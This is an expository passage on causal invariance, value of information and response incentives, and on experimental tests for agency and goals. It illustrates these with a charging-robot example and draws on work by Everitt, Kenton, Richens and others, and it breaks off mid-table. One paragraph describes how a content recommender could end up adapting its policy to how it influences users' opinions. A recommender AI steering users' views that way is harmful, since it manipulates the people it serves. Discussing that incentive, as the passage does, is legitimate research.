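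To find the ancestors, Zhang and colleagues first run invariant causal prediction with the reward as the target. They then make each selected feature a target in turn, using the features one step earlier as candidates, until they find no new features. Like invariant causal prediction itself, the method has to test subsets of features, which can take a lot of computation. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of features to account for the repeated tests.

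The paper's two sets of assumptions are in tension. The abstraction can hold across environments only if they change just the features outside the reward's ancestors. Otherwise, the same state would lead to different futures in different environments. But if the ancestors behave identically everywhere, the reward also has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the procedure selects no variables. In the paper's linear experiment, the training environments changed the noise of all three variables, including the two the method kept.

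Different policies can supply the missing variation. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats each policy as an environment. A robot that charges often encounters a different mix of battery levels than one that charges rarely, but the battery and charger work the same way for both. The method looks for the direct causes of each variable's next value, so it can work within a single task.

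### Experiments on block MDPs

In the linear experiment, the third variable was an effect of the second and otherwise irrelevant. A predictor that used only the two selected variables had no error when Zhang and colleagues set the third to new values. An ordinary regression on all three put some weight on the third, so its error grew without limit as those values became more extreme.

For images, Zhang and colleagues replaced invariant causal prediction with neural networks. One part of the system learns features that predict the next image and the reward. Another part tries to guess the environment from those features, and training penalizes the features when it succeeds. The researchers tested the system on simulated tasks:

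- In Cheetah Run, where a two-legged figure has to run, they trained on two background colors and tested on two others. The system predicted the dynamics better than a model trained on pooled data and better than invariant risk minimization, which was hard to tune.
- When the camera angle changed instead and the system had to imitate an expert, its errors grew on the new angle, but more slowly than those of the other methods.
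- In a cart-and-pole task, they added a feature equal to one of the true state variables multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. They also added noise to the true variable, which made the copy more attractive. The gap between training and test performance was much smaller than with standard reinforcement learning.

These results show that a system can learn to ignore a changing background or a misleading copy while it learns to act. However, each experiment had a known nuisance that varied between environments. The penalty also removes any feature that reveals the environment, even a useful one. If building B had older batteries, the battery level would be a clue to the building, so the penalty would push the system to discard the one feature the robot needs. This can happen in real buildings, although block MDPs assume it doesn't.

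Zhang and colleagues also bound how far an imperfect abstraction can mislead. If $Q$ is the true expected return of an action and $\bar Q$ the return predicted from the abstraction, then

$$|Q - \bar Q| \leq \frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $J_R$ and $J_D$ are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next state, $L$ limits how quickly the expected return can change between similar states, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in their reinforcement learning experiment, the denominator multiplies the errors by 100. A small mistake about what matters can therefore permit a large mistake about the return.

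### Causes of the return that leave the choice unchanged

Some causes of the return give no reason to act differently. Suppose the robot receives a bonus of 2 on public holidays, whatever it does. A holiday raises the return, so the abstraction must keep track of it. But the gain or loss from a trip to the charger is the same as on any other day.

Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, therefore compare actions instead of whole outcomes. For features $x$, action $t$ and a baseline action $t_0$, they define the effect of $t$ in environment $e$ as

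$$\tau_e(x, t) = E_e[Y \mid x, \text{action } t] - E_e[Y \mid x, \text{action } t_0]$$

A set of features is *effect-invariant* if this difference is the same in every environment. In their leading example, the outcome is

$$Y := 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + \text{noise}$$

where $e$ is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other, $U$ is hidden, and $T$ is 1 for treatment and 0 for none. The environment acts directly on the outcome, so no set of observed features passes the usual invariance test. Yet the effect of treatment is $1 + X$ in both environments, and the best policy in both is to treat whenever $X$ is above −1. On a sample from this model, the test of full invariance rejected $X$ with a p-value of 0.01, while the test of effect-invariance gave 0.64.

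Under further assumptions, a policy based on an effect-invariant set does better in new environments than the best policy that ignores the features. If the environments also vary enough, no other policy does better in its worst case. The data must include every action in every kind of situation, much as the two robots sometimes had to act at random.

A still weaker condition would require only that the same action be best in every environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that this condition is not enough for their guarantees. But it is closer to what we need for judging behavior, because a robot has a reason to respond to a feature only if the feature can change which action is best.

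### Value of information and response incentives

Decision theory has criteria for which features a goal gives reason to respond to. A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph in which some variables are decisions and some are utilities, which the decision-maker wants to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker observes that variable before choosing.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, start with variables that the decision-maker already observes. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. An observed variable $X$ is *material* if removing the observation lowers it:

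$$V^*(\text{without observing } X) < V^*(\text{observing } X)$$

A variable has *value of information* if it would be material once the decision-maker could observe it. The definition excludes anything the decision affects, since nobody can observe the result of a choice before making it.

The graphical test uses *d-separation* to determine when some variables screen off others. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. Observing a variable in the middle of a chain of causes blocks the path through it, and so does observing a common cause. A common effect blocks the path unless we observe it or something it affects. $X$ can have value of information only if it is not d-separated from the utilities that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the decision-maker observes. Everitt and colleagues prove that no better test is possible from the graph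 alone, because whenever a variable meets this condition, some choice of probabilities and utilities gives it value.

A policy responds to $X$ if setting $X$ to some value would change the decision in at least one case. $X$ has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. The graphical test starts by deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that, by the d-separation test, can't be useful. $X$ can have a response incentive only if a directed path from $X$ to the decision remains.

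A feature can have a response incentive without having value of information, and the reverse is also possible. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender affects neither. Race has a response incentive because a student of another race might have attended another school and received another prediction. It has no value of information because it adds nothing once the school is known. Gender has neither a response incentive nor value of information. If the university stops using the school to make predictions, race gains value of information and loses its response incentive.

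Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give a simpler reason for the distinction. A pilot whose altitude sensors were broken beyond repair would still benefit from knowing the altitude, but could not respond to it. The response incentive is the fairer standard for judging behavior because it doesn't require an agent to react to things it cannot detect.

### The robot with and without its gauge

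Charging is worth 8.5 whether the battery is low or full, while not charging is worth 3 when it is low and 9.5 when it is full. In building A, where the battery is low half the time, the best policy depends on what the robot can see.

| What the robot sees | Best policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge and lamp | Charge if the gauge reads low | 9.0 |
| Gauge only | Charge if the gauge reads low | 9.0 |
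| Lamp only | Charge if the lamp is on | 8.675 |
| Neither | Always charge | 8.5 |

The lamp adds nothing when the gauge is visible, but when the gauge is hidden, a lit lamp means a 90 percent chance of a low battery. Charging is then worth 8.5, and not charging is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 3.65. If the lamp is off, not charging is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.85, which is better than 8.5. Following the lamp therefore yields 8.675 on average, 0.175 more than always charging.

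So a goal can give reason to respond to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. The lamp matters only because it carries information about the battery. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a program recommends how many calories to eat. The right amount depends on the user's physical activity, which the program can't measure, so it relies on a step count. An estimate of walking distance would add nothing, because it is computed from the step count.

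The diagram for the robot gives these answers:

| Variable | Value of information, gauge visible | Response incentive, gauge visible | Value of information, gauge hidden | Response incentive, gauge hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lamp | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Schedule | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Here "gauge visible" means the robot sees both the gauge and the lamp. When the gauge is hidden, the battery has no response incentive because the lamp depends on the schedule, not the battery. If someone swaps in a full battery, the lamp doesn't change and the robot still goes to the charger. An observer might conclude that the robot doesn't care about its charge, although it is doing as well as it can with what it sees.

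A correlation can also be too weak to matter. The robot should skip the charger only if the chance of a low battery is below 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. If the lamp were right 80 percent of the time instead of 90, an unlit lamp would leave a 20 percent chance of a low battery. Skipping the charger would then be worth 8.2, less than the 8.5 from charging, so the robot should always charge and ignore the lamp. The graph is the same at either accuracy, so the graphical test can only rule out that a feature has value.

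Because the gauge is hidden, the choice of environments also matters. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study environments that affect the reward only by changing the distribution of observed and hidden features. They argue that a search for invariant policies is relevant only if some features are hidden. A robot that sees its gauge can use the same rule in every such building, but one that sees only the lamp depends on the link between lamp and battery and would do badly where the lamp misleads.

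### A different goal

Suppose the robot's only task is to switch off lit lamps. It gains 1 for switching off a lit lamp and loses 1 for switching on a dark one. The lamp is now a direct reason to act. A robot that sees the lamp earns 0.5 on average, since the lamp is on half the time, and knowing the battery level adds nothing. If the robot can see the gauge but not the lamp, the battery becomes the useful sign, and pressing the switch whenever the battery is low earns 0.4 on average. The new task swaps the roles of the lamp and the battery without changing any mechanism in the building.

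The details of the goal matter too. If the penalty for a trip to the charger were 7 instead of 1, charging on a low battery would be worth 2.5 and not charging would still be worth 3. The robot should then never charge, so the gauge would be useless to it, even though finishing the task would still be its goal.

Which features are substantive therefore depends on the goal, but the answer is not arbitrary. Once we fix the goal, the mechanisms and what the robot can observe, two people who disagree about whether the lamp matters can calculate the expected returns and find out which of them is wrong. Carey and colleagues make a similar point about incentives, noting that a safe altitude is different for an airplane and a helicopter. The notion of a safe altitude isn't arbitrary just because it depends on the aircraft.

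The method cannot choose the goal. The question of which changes of situation matter is incomplete without a specified goal.

### When the goal is unknown

To decide whether a robot has a drive to keep itself charged, we need to know which differences between buildings would matter to a robot with that drive. But when the robot fails to charge, we may be tempted to change our description of the drive until the failure makes sense. This is a serious problem if we are trying to find out what the robot's goal is.

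Without limits on the possible goals, we can always find one that justifies a policy's behavior. For any policy, we can define a return of 1 for the action it chooses and 0 for every other action. The policy is then optimal, and the goal gives it a reason for every response to a feature. Under this rule, visiting the charger when the lamp is on counts as a goal for the lamp-follower. This construction resembles the variable $V$ that passed every invariance test by definition, and the remedy is similar. We have to state the goal before seeing the behavior in a new setting, so that the behavior can contradict it.

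In some settings, two different goals can lead to the same behavior. In building A with the gauge hidden, a robot that wants to finish its task and a robot that wants to visit the charger under a lit lamp should act identically, so observing more shifts there would not distinguish them. If both robots can see and use a gauge and someone puts the lamp on a timer, they should act differently, because only the robot that wants to finish its task has a reason to follow the gauge.

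Even this comparison assumes that the robot is good at pursuing its goal. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behavior only imperfectly, and that the prediction assumes the agent is smart enough to do what helps it. A robot that trained with its gauge covered may keep following the lamp after someone uncovers the gauge, because it never learned to read it. Its behavior would match the goal of visiting the lamp, but the cause might be a lack of skill.

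Everitt and colleagues note three limits of the diagrams: the causal relations must be known, the graphical tests can't compare the strength of different incentives, and relations that change over time are hard to draw. Carey and colleagues also cite an argument that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. An observer who doesn't know the robot's goal or how its charger works could explain the same missed trip by a different goal or by the robot's belief that the charger is dead.

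## When a change in how actions work should change behavior

Whether the robot has reason to recharge depends on what a trip to the charger achieves, as well as on its battery level and what it can see. If someone disconnects the charger, a low battery is no longer a reason to go there, and a robot that used to go there should stop.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Under this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Under a definition based only on what a system actually does, the rock can count as an agent because it serves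 a purpose perfectly.

### Mechanisms as variables

Kenton and colleagues state the definition formally by giving every variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. Whether the robot makes a trip on a given shift is an ordinary variable, and its mechanism variable is the robot's policy. The battery's charge at the start of work is another, and its mechanism variable specifies whether a trip fills the battery. A *mechanized* structural causal model contains both kinds of variable. An arrow from one mechanism variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. If the robot is adaptable, an arrow runs from the charge's mechanism variable to the policy.

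The timing of a change determines whether an agent can adapt to it. A *pre-policy intervention* happens before the agent chooses a policy, and the agent knows about it. A *post-policy intervention* happens after the agent has chosen. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of a man who waters his lawn. If he knows that the lawn now has grass that needs less water, he can water it less. He cannot adapt his policy to something that happens to the grass after he has chosen that policy.

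Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a system that faces the same task many times and learns only from earlier rounds. The system can adapt to a change that lasts through all the rounds, but not to a change in a single round after its learning has settled. Disconnecting the charger for a year is therefore a pre-policy intervention, while disconnecting it for one shift without notice is a post-policy one.

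### When the best action changes

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. Finding it gives the mouse a utility of 1. A mouse that goes right can find the cheese by moving right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead:

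$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Going left finds the cheese with probability 0.30. The table shows what happens when the two numbers change.

| $p$ (ice) | $q$ (cheese) | Chance if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
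| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

Reversing either number reverses the best move, but reversing both leaves it unchanged. The advantage of going right is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which is positive whenever $p$ and $q$ lie on the same side of one half. In the last row, the floor is more slippery and the mouse finds the cheese less often, yet it should still go right. A changed mechanism therefore gives a reason for different behavior only if it changes the ranking of the actions. A mouse that goes right in both the first and fourth rows is doing what its goal requires, even though an observer might think it was ignoring the ice.

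For the robot, the same calculation gives these expected returns:

| Battery | Charger | Trip | No trip | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Working | 8.5 | 3 | Trip |
| Low | Disconnected | 2 | 3 | No trip |
| Full | Working | 8.5 | 9.5 | No trip |
| Full | Disconnected | 8.5 | 9.5 | No trip |

If the charger is dead, going to it on a low battery leaves the robot's chance of finishing at 0.3. The trip is then worth 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, while staying is worth 3. The change is substantive because it reverses the ranking of going and staying on a low battery. Staying is now best at every reading, so the gauge is no longer useful. A response incentive concerns how one policy reacts to different readings, but here the robot needs a different policy.

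A worn charger might not have this effect. Suppose a trip on a low battery raises the chance of finishing only to 0.5. The trip is then worth 4 instead of 8.5, a large loss, but 4 is still more than 3. The robot has no reason to change its behavior until the chance of finishing after a trip falls below 0.4.

### Separating ends from means

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. In outline, it has three steps:

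1. For each pair of variables, including the mechanism variables, hold all the others fixed by intervention, vary one of the pair, and check whether the distribution of the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of a variable $W$ to the mechanism of a variable $V$. Check whether $V$'s mechanism still responds when $W$ no longer affects anything else, and whether it stops responding when $V$ no longer affects anything. If the answer to both is yes, the arrow is *terminal*.
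3. Label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility wherever a terminal arrow runs from $W$'s mechanism to $V$'s. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the arrow from the utility's mechanism to the mouse's policy is terminal, but the arrow from the ice to the policy is not. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

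The same experiment can show whether a robot wants a charged battery for its own sake. The experimenter powers the robot from a cable, so that finishing the task no longer depends on the battery, and gives it time to learn this. The experimenter then connects and disconnects the charger for long periods. A robot that wants only to finish its task will stay away in both conditions, because a trip now carries a penalty of 1 and achieves nothing. A robot that wants charge for its own sake will visit the charger when it is connected and stop when it is disconnected. A robot that only follows the lamp will make the same trips in both conditions.

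The procedure is guaranteed to find the right diagram only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally under every intervention and always break ties the same way. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, and the agents must know about the change. Each connected group of decisions and utilities must belong to a single agent. If a person and a robot share one utility, for example, the procedure treats them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to worked examples, not to trained systems, whose mistakes could make them seem not to pursue the goal.

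### Mechanisms that depend on one another

Causal methods usually assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one leaves the others unchanged and knowing one gives no information about the others. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption for agents. If disconnecting the charger leads the robot to stop visiting it, one intervention has changed two mechanisms, and anyone who knows the robot's policy has learned something about the charger. Kenton and colleagues keep a weaker assumption, that only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms. They conclude that methods based on independent mechanisms apply only to data produced without agents, which probably excludes sociological data and the records of learning agents.

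A goal-driven robot should change its behavior when its actions stop working, which is a problem for invariant causal prediction when the target is the robot's action. Suppose a gauge-following robot learns its policy separately in each building. Whenever its battery is low, it goes to the charger in the building where the charger works, but it never does so where the charger is dead. The relation between battery and trip differs between the buildings, so {battery} fails the invariance test. For a rigid robot that went to the charger on every low battery in both buildings, {battery} would pass. Using invariance of behavior as a test for a drive would therefore favor the rigid robot, even though its trips to the dead charger are wasted.

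Adding "charger connected" to the list of features solves this, because in both buildings the adaptable robot makes a trip exactly when the battery is low and the charger works. We can also describe the robot with a mechanized model, in which its policy differs between the buildings but depends on the other mechanisms in the same way, since the robot always adopts the policy with the highest expected return. So for an adaptable system, the invariant relation may be the one that selects the policy.

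Dependent mechanisms can also make incentive diagrams misleading. Everitt and colleagues proposed that a content recommender should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. In their diagram, the recommender then had no incentive to influence the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such a model from data on users' past behavior. If users began to respond differently to recommended content, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would be adapting to how it influences people, which the original diagram cannot show. Such diagrams are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

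### What a robot must know in order to adapt

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must know to respond well to many changes. It measures performance by *regret*, the amount by which a policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible. The changes are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting the battery to full or swapping on and off for the lamp.

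Suppose an agent has a policy with low regret for every such change. Richens and Everitt prove that these policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect the agent's utility, directly or indirectly. The model is exact when regret is zero, but as regret increases from zero, the possible error in its probabilities grows in proportion, and the model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

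The proof looks for the changes at which the agent switches from one action to another. To see how this works, hide the robot's gauge and lamp and treat the expected returns with a working charger as its utility. As before, charging is better than staying whenever the chance of a low battery is above 1/6.5. Now tell the robot that someone will install a full battery with probability $m$ and otherwise leave the battery alone. If the battery is normally low with probability $b$, a robot without regret switches from charging to staying when

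$$(1-m)\,b = \frac{1}{6.5}$$

If the robot switches at $m = 0.69$, then $b$ is about 0.5, so we can infer from the robot's choices alone that the battery is low about half the time. If we repeat this with the schedule set to night and the robot switches at $m = 0.83$, the battery is low on about 90 percent of night shifts, so we have also learned how the schedule affects the battery. A robot with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch slightly too early or too late, so an estimate of 0.5 would mean only that the true value lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

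The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that the utility function is known. It also assumes that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment, because if one were, the agent would have no need to adapt. The result holds for "almost all" decision problems rather than all of them, because finely balanced probabilities can hide a variable's influence.

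The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision must not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects its utility. Labeling an image satisfies this, but most control tasks do not. The robot example above satisfied it only because we made the effect of a trip part of the utility function, which assumed that the robot knew what the charger does. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to actions that change the environment, because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs.

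Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policies as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. An outsider could reconstruct the model from the policies, but this doesn't show that the agent uses one. A huge list of the best policy for every possible change would also meet the conditions. Real agents are robust to far fewer changes, and Richens and Everitt expect that one could recover only part of the causal model from them.

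### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a later theorem for agents whose actions change the world. The theorem varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. A goal may consist of up to $n$ subgoals in a fixed order, such as visiting one room and then another, or of a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

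Suppose that a charger works on only some attempts and we want to know how often. We could offer the robot a choice between two goals: that at most $k$ of its next hundred trips charge the battery, or that more than $k$ do. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice changes when $k$ is about 95, the charger works about 95 percent of the time. In general, if $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reconstructed probability $\hat P$ satisfies

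$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.10 when $n = 11$ and 0.03 when $n = 101$. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, even from an agent that often fails. If an agent optimizes only the immediate result of its first action, we can infer nothing certain about these probabilities from its policy. Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models in experiments even when agents strongly violated the assumption of competence.

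However, this theorem assumes that the environment's mechanisms never change. It implies that a robot that can achieve many goals has information about what its charger does now, but not that the robot would respond correctly after someone disconnected the charger.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires competence at fewer goals. For agents that act at random, the result requires $\delta$ to be below one half, and the reconstructed model is less accurate. Cifuentes adds that an agent that is optimal only for goals about its observations may not need to know the true probabilities.

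### Changes that the robot does not know about

If a robot keeps visiting a disconnected charger because it doesn't know about the disconnection, its behavior isn't evidence against a drive. Kenton and colleagues say only that the mouse would adapt if it were aware of the change. An unannounced disconnection is a post-policy intervention until the robot has had a chance to learn about it.

We can calculate how much evidence the robot needs before it should stop making trips on a low battery. If it believes the charger works with probability $c$, such a trip is worth $8.5c + 2(1-c)$. This exceeds 3 when $c$ is above about 15 percent, so a robot that is 99 percent sure of its charger should go. Suppose the charger's condition stays the same and the robot learns only whether it finished each task. A failure after a trip on a low battery has probability 0.7 if the charger is dead and 0.05 if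 it works. After two failures in a row, the robot should still be 34 percent confident in the charger and try again. After a third, its confidence should fall to about 3 percent, and it should stay away.

A lack of evidence doesn't explain why a robot continues after fifty failures. An observer must therefore check what evidence the robot had, and whether it could use it, before treating a lack of response as a lack of drive. Richens and Everitt avoid this problem by telling the agent which change has occurred. They note that unknown changes are at least as hard to adapt to, so any knowledge an agent needs for known changes it also needs for unknown ones.

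### Policies that no longer learn

A thermostat would keep switching on a heater that someone had rebuilt to cool the room. Because it would not adapt to this change, the thermostat is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most products of reinforcement learning the same way. After training, the policy is *frozen*, meaning that it no longer changes, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

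This reply saves the definition by attributing agency to a larger system than the one under observation. If our robot trained with a working charger and now visits a dead one for years, its training process may have been sensitive to what chargers do, but the robot in the building isn't, and that earlier sensitivity doesn't improve its behavior there.

MacDermott and colleagues give a more detailed answer, in which adaptation comes in degrees. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish four ways a system can adapt, namely evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes in its environment or its goal. Whether the robot adapts therefore depends on which change it faces and how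 long it has to respond.

A frozen policy can also respond to a change that appears among its inputs. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent adapts without further training because its policy takes the change as an input. If an indicator light shows whether the charger is connected, the fixed rule "go if the battery is low and the light is on" handles a disconnection without any learning. Language models can similarly pick up some things from a prompt after training has ended. So a policy isn't necessarily insensitive to how actions work just because it is frozen.

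### The modeler's choice of variables

Whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. In a model with all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeler leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeler leaves out correctness instead.

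In the same way, a model that leaves out finishing and the return would make the battery's charge look like the robot's ultimate goal. The model would correctly represent the robot's trips as depending on whether they charge the battery. With the missing variables added, the cable experiment could show that charge is only a means. But another variable might lie further downstream, so a conclusion about ultimate goals always depends on which variables the model includes.

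Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their main target is a measure that MacDermott and three co-authors proposed in 2024, a measure of how well we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it maximizes some utility. If a mouse's world contains no cheese, or if both directions lead into the same black hole, walking at random is as good as any other strategy, so the mouse's behavior cannot show what it wants. Even a mouse that runs toward cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger.

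The missing cheese is less of a problem for the account of Kenton and colleagues, because an experimenter can add cheese and see whether the mouse's policy changes. Experiments can also distinguish between some of the more specific goals, for example by swapping one cheese for another or feeding the mouse beforehand. But no finite set of experiments can distinguish between all possible goals, so someone must choose which differences to test.

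Looking inside the system may not remove that choice. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this failure may be due to the classifiers, but they think networks can realize the same goal in too many different ways for such a search to work.

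They do accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions explicit. For the disconnected charger, researchers would need to state which variables the model includes, which alternative goals they are considering, and how much time and information the robot had to adapt. Observers who agree on these points can still disagree about whether the robot will stop its trips, but they can settle that by watching it.

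## How the range of environments decides what counts as spurious

A relation may be invariant across two buildings and fail in a third. Investigators can therefore make a feature count as spurious by adding a building to the set, or keep it from counting as spurious by leaving one out. If they can choose the set freely, a test of invariance is no less arbitrary than the judgment it was meant to replace. They choose both the changes that a relation has to hold under and the labels that record which environment each case came from.

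### Valid interventions

Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor that works in far more environments than the ones it trained on. Their full set covers every possible experimental condition, including hypothetical ones, and they mention environments in which someone switches off the Sun. It can't cover every change, however, because prediction becomes impossible if an intervention may alter the target's own mechanism at will. They therefore admit only *valid* interventions. An intervention is valid if the causal graph still has no loops, the variance of the target given its direct causes stays within a finite range, and

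$$E[Y^e \mid Pa(Y)] = E[Y \mid Pa(Y)]$$

so that the target keeps the same expected value given its direct causes. Across all the environments that valid interventions can produce, a predictor is invariant if and only if it uses just the direct causes, and that predictor also has the lowest worst-case error.

An investigator must already know the direct causes to apply this definition. If the target is whether the robot finishes without charging, reversing the lamp is valid, because the chance of finishing at each battery level stays the same. Powering the robot from a cable is invalid, because a low battery would then no longer matter. But someone who believed that the lamp causes the robot to finish would exclude the reversed buildings as invalid, because finishing relates to the lamp differently there. The lamp would then be invariant across the remaining buildings.

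The set of environments also includes buildings that may never exist. Even if every lamp in the world followed the shift schedule, the lamp would count as spurious, because someone could rewire it. That standard is reasonable for identifying causes, but it is less useful to a robot deciding whether to trust its lamp, since the robot needs to know how often people actually rewire lamps.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, work out how large the set of environments must be for an invariant predictor to have the lowest worst-case error. Their *controllability condition* requires that for every environment in the set, the set also contains a modified version in which only the invariant feature is useful for prediction. In their example of recognizing animals in photographs, the invariant feature is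 the animal's appearance. For any picture of a dog on grass, a photographer could reproduce the light and wind in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen, so that the background doesn't help identify the animal.

If the set of environments contains only photographs of animals in their natural habitats, the background always adds information, and a predictor that ignores it is not the best one. If the set is large enough to include photographs taken in complete darkness, the animal's appearance is no longer invariant either, and the problem has no reasonable solution. The advice to ignore the background therefore holds only for sets between these extremes.

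### Labels that divide the data

Suppose the lamp matches the battery's state 90 percent of the time in building A and 80 percent of the time in building C, and the battery is low on half the shifts in both. If an analyst sorts the records by building, the robot finishes 36.5 percent of the shifts with a lit lamp in A and 43 percent in C, so the lamp fails the test of invariance. If the analyst instead sorts the same records by day of the week, and each day has equal numbers of shifts from the two buildings, the lamp passes, because the robot finishes about 40 percent of shifts with a lit lamp and about 85 percent with an unlit one on every day.

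Records often lose the labels that would expose a spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits behind MNIST came from different writers working under different conditions. MNIST's creators shuffled the digits to make the training and test sets alike, which removed the information about what stays stable across writers. Splitting a shuffled dataset at random does not restore that information, because both halves follow the same distribution.

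Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to recover useful environments from data without environment labels. They note that such labels implicitly define the variation a method should learn to ignore. Their method, EIIL, first trains an ordinary classifier as a reference. It then sorts the training examples into two environments so that the reference classifier's features violate invariance as strongly as possible. Finally, it trains a new classifier on these environments with an existing method such as invariant risk minimization.

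Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, most of which show the birds against their usual background. The inferred environments mostly separated birds on matching backgrounds from those on mismatched ones. Training on this split raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of photographs by 18 percent over ordinary training. They also prove that if the reference classifier uses only the spurious feature, sorting examples by whether that feature agrees with the label violates invariance the most. But the method can't check whether this condition holds, and it treats whatever the reference classifier relies on as the feature to ignore.

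### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the matter

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can identify the invariant features from unlabeled data alone. Their example has two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label. In the pooled data, the first feature agrees with the label 75 percent of the time and the second 85 percent of the time. The two agreements are independent, so both features match the label in 63.75 percent of cases. Two quite different processes could have produced these data:

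| Process | First feature agrees with the label | Second feature agrees with the label | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other | First |
| Two | 80% in one environment, 70% in the other | 85% in both | Second |

Anyone who knows which environment each case came from can tell the two processes apart. Without that knowledge, the data are identical, so any method must give the same answer for both and will be wrong for at least one. Lin and colleagues show that this problem arises for any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label, because another process generates the same distribution with a different set of invariant features, including some that were spurious under the original process.

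They confirmed this with images. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is the invariant feature and its color is spurious. They built a second dataset, MCOLOR, by the other process, so that color is invariant and shape is spurious. The table shows accuracy in a test environment where the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10 percent of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST (%) | MCOLOR (%) |
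|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
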